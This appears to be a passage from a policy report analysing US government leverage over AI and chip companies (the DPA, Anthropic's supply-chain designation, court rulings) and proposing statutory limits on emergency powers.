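Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 over a personal scandal, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. The Washington Post reported that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the DPA as leverage to bring him back. The report relied on three unnamed people, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. One of them said the government could force Nvidia to move more production to military projects, which would have reduced its profits.

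A Pentagon official, also unnamed, replied that the conversations "never happened" and that neither man had made such a proposal, according to Hindustan Times' *Pentagon denies Hegseth, other officials weighed using Cold War-era law*. Both sides rely on anonymous sources, so the account remains unproven. It is unclear whether the idea reached Trump or Nvidia, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said the board had not felt threatened. Trump has said publicly that he pressed the board to take Huang back, and Nvidia has acknowledged receiving input from senior levels of government, according to The Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board*.

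The Defense Production Act gives no power to appoint an executive, and its priority section excludes employment contracts. A rated order must also serve national defence, so an order for chips that the military did not need could be challenged in court. But if the board gives in to a threat, no court will rule on whether it was lawful. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Post that the law did not support tying Nvidia up in government contracts, and that export controls would be more effective.

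### The dispute over state power

Supporters of broad powers first argue that a commander who relies on an AI system needs to know that it will keep working, because a refusal in combat could cost lives. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank aligned with President Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that takes on critical military work and then keeps control over lawful uses. Michael likewise argues that no private company should insert its opinions into the chain of command.

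This argument is strongest when the state has no substitute. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had not raised the same concerns. If so, Anthropic could veto uses of its own product but not military policy. Its Mythos model was harder to replace, and several agencies kept working with the company on it after the designation.

Supporters also want to keep advanced models from adversaries, which may require the government to stop a transfer before a court can hold a full hearing. In June, Senator Jim Banks asked the administration how it could protect model weights from theft by China. Even critics of the June order could accept a power to stop transfers quickly if it were temporary and aimed at a specific transfer.

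The main objection to these rights is that an official who can shut a company out of its market could use that power to coerce it on matters the law does not let him decide. Seventeen former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit that its ruling would let any administration punish companies that fall out of favour, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also said developers would have less reason to build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation.

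The effect on investment is less certain. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. The government's lawyers pointed out that the company's valuation had risen anyway. Lin attributed this resilience to her injunction, which had kept the measures from taking effect. A smaller developer might not have survived long enough to get an injunction.

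Unclear rules make both problems worse. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government customer for unpaid bills is now a supply-chain risk. The trade association CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), also complains of uncertainty for contractors. Giving the state everything it wants would create a further danger, because a government with powerful models, its own machines and no outside supplier watching could use them against its citizens or political opponents. Few people would be in a position to notice.

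### Limits on the state

Congress could keep the emergency powers and make them harder to misuse. For the hypothetical developer, a statute might provide:

> Only the Secretary of Defense may order a call-up or request the model from escrow. Nobody who negotiated with the developer may prepare the assessment. Before acting, the secretary must sign a finding that states the need, the alternatives considered and why they are inadequate. The order lapses after 30 days unless the secretary signs a new finding. The armed services committees must receive every finding within two days. The developer may challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, which must rule within ten days. The order stays in force until the court rules. The government may use the machines and the model only for the stated need, and an inspector general reviews the records every month. No official may offer or threaten an order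 to obtain anything else.

Three such orders would cover a full call-up. The finding can be one page with a classified annex, so it need not delay an urgent order. A court would still have a reason written before the decision, which it lacked in Anthropic's case. If the negotiator could not also be the assessor, Michael's memo would have been excluded.

The court needs a deadline because even expedited cases can be slow. Anthropic waited 200 days for the D.C. Circuit's judgment on an expedited schedule. The California court took 17 days to grant a preliminary injunction, about as long as the June export controls lasted. Ruling within ten days would be demanding for judges, but the issue would be narrow. If the developer won, the state would have paid up to $4.8 million in rent for machines it should not have taken.

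The ban on threats would be the hardest part to enforce, because officials can make threats by telephone. The statute could require officials to log every contact with a company about a possible order. Courts may also defer to the secretary during a war, as the D.C. Circuit did in April, so the reports to Congress should not depend on a lawsuit.

Existing laws contain some of these limits:

| Safeguard | DPA Title I | Section 3252 | FASCSA | Export controls | UK Civil Contingencies Act |
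|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | President, who delegates widely | Defense secretary | Head of the agency | Commerce Department | Senior ministers |
| Written findings | Only to control a material's general distribution | Yes | Yes | No public findings for an order to one company | Yes |
| Time limit on a measure | None | None | None, but an annual review | None | 30 days, renewable |
| Legislature | Annual report | Notice with reasons | Notice | Annual report | Vote within seven days |
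| Court review | Ordinary courts | Ordinary courts | D.C. Circuit | Very limited | Ordinary courts |
| Deadline for the court | None | None | None | None | None |

The DPA lets the government compel a company to work, yet it has fewer safeguards than the two laws that only let the government exclude a supplier. H.R. 7688 would add an emergency condition to Title I, but it would not set a time limit on individual rated orders or create a faster route to court.

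None of these laws specifically limits what officials may do with a model after they obtain it. A developer that wants such limits has to negotiate them, as Anthropic tried to do, and might then face exclusion under the D.C. Circuit's ruling. It would be safer to leave the limits out of the model's training and let an independent inspector enforce them, because the majority relied heavily on Anthropic's ability to build its restrictions into Claude.
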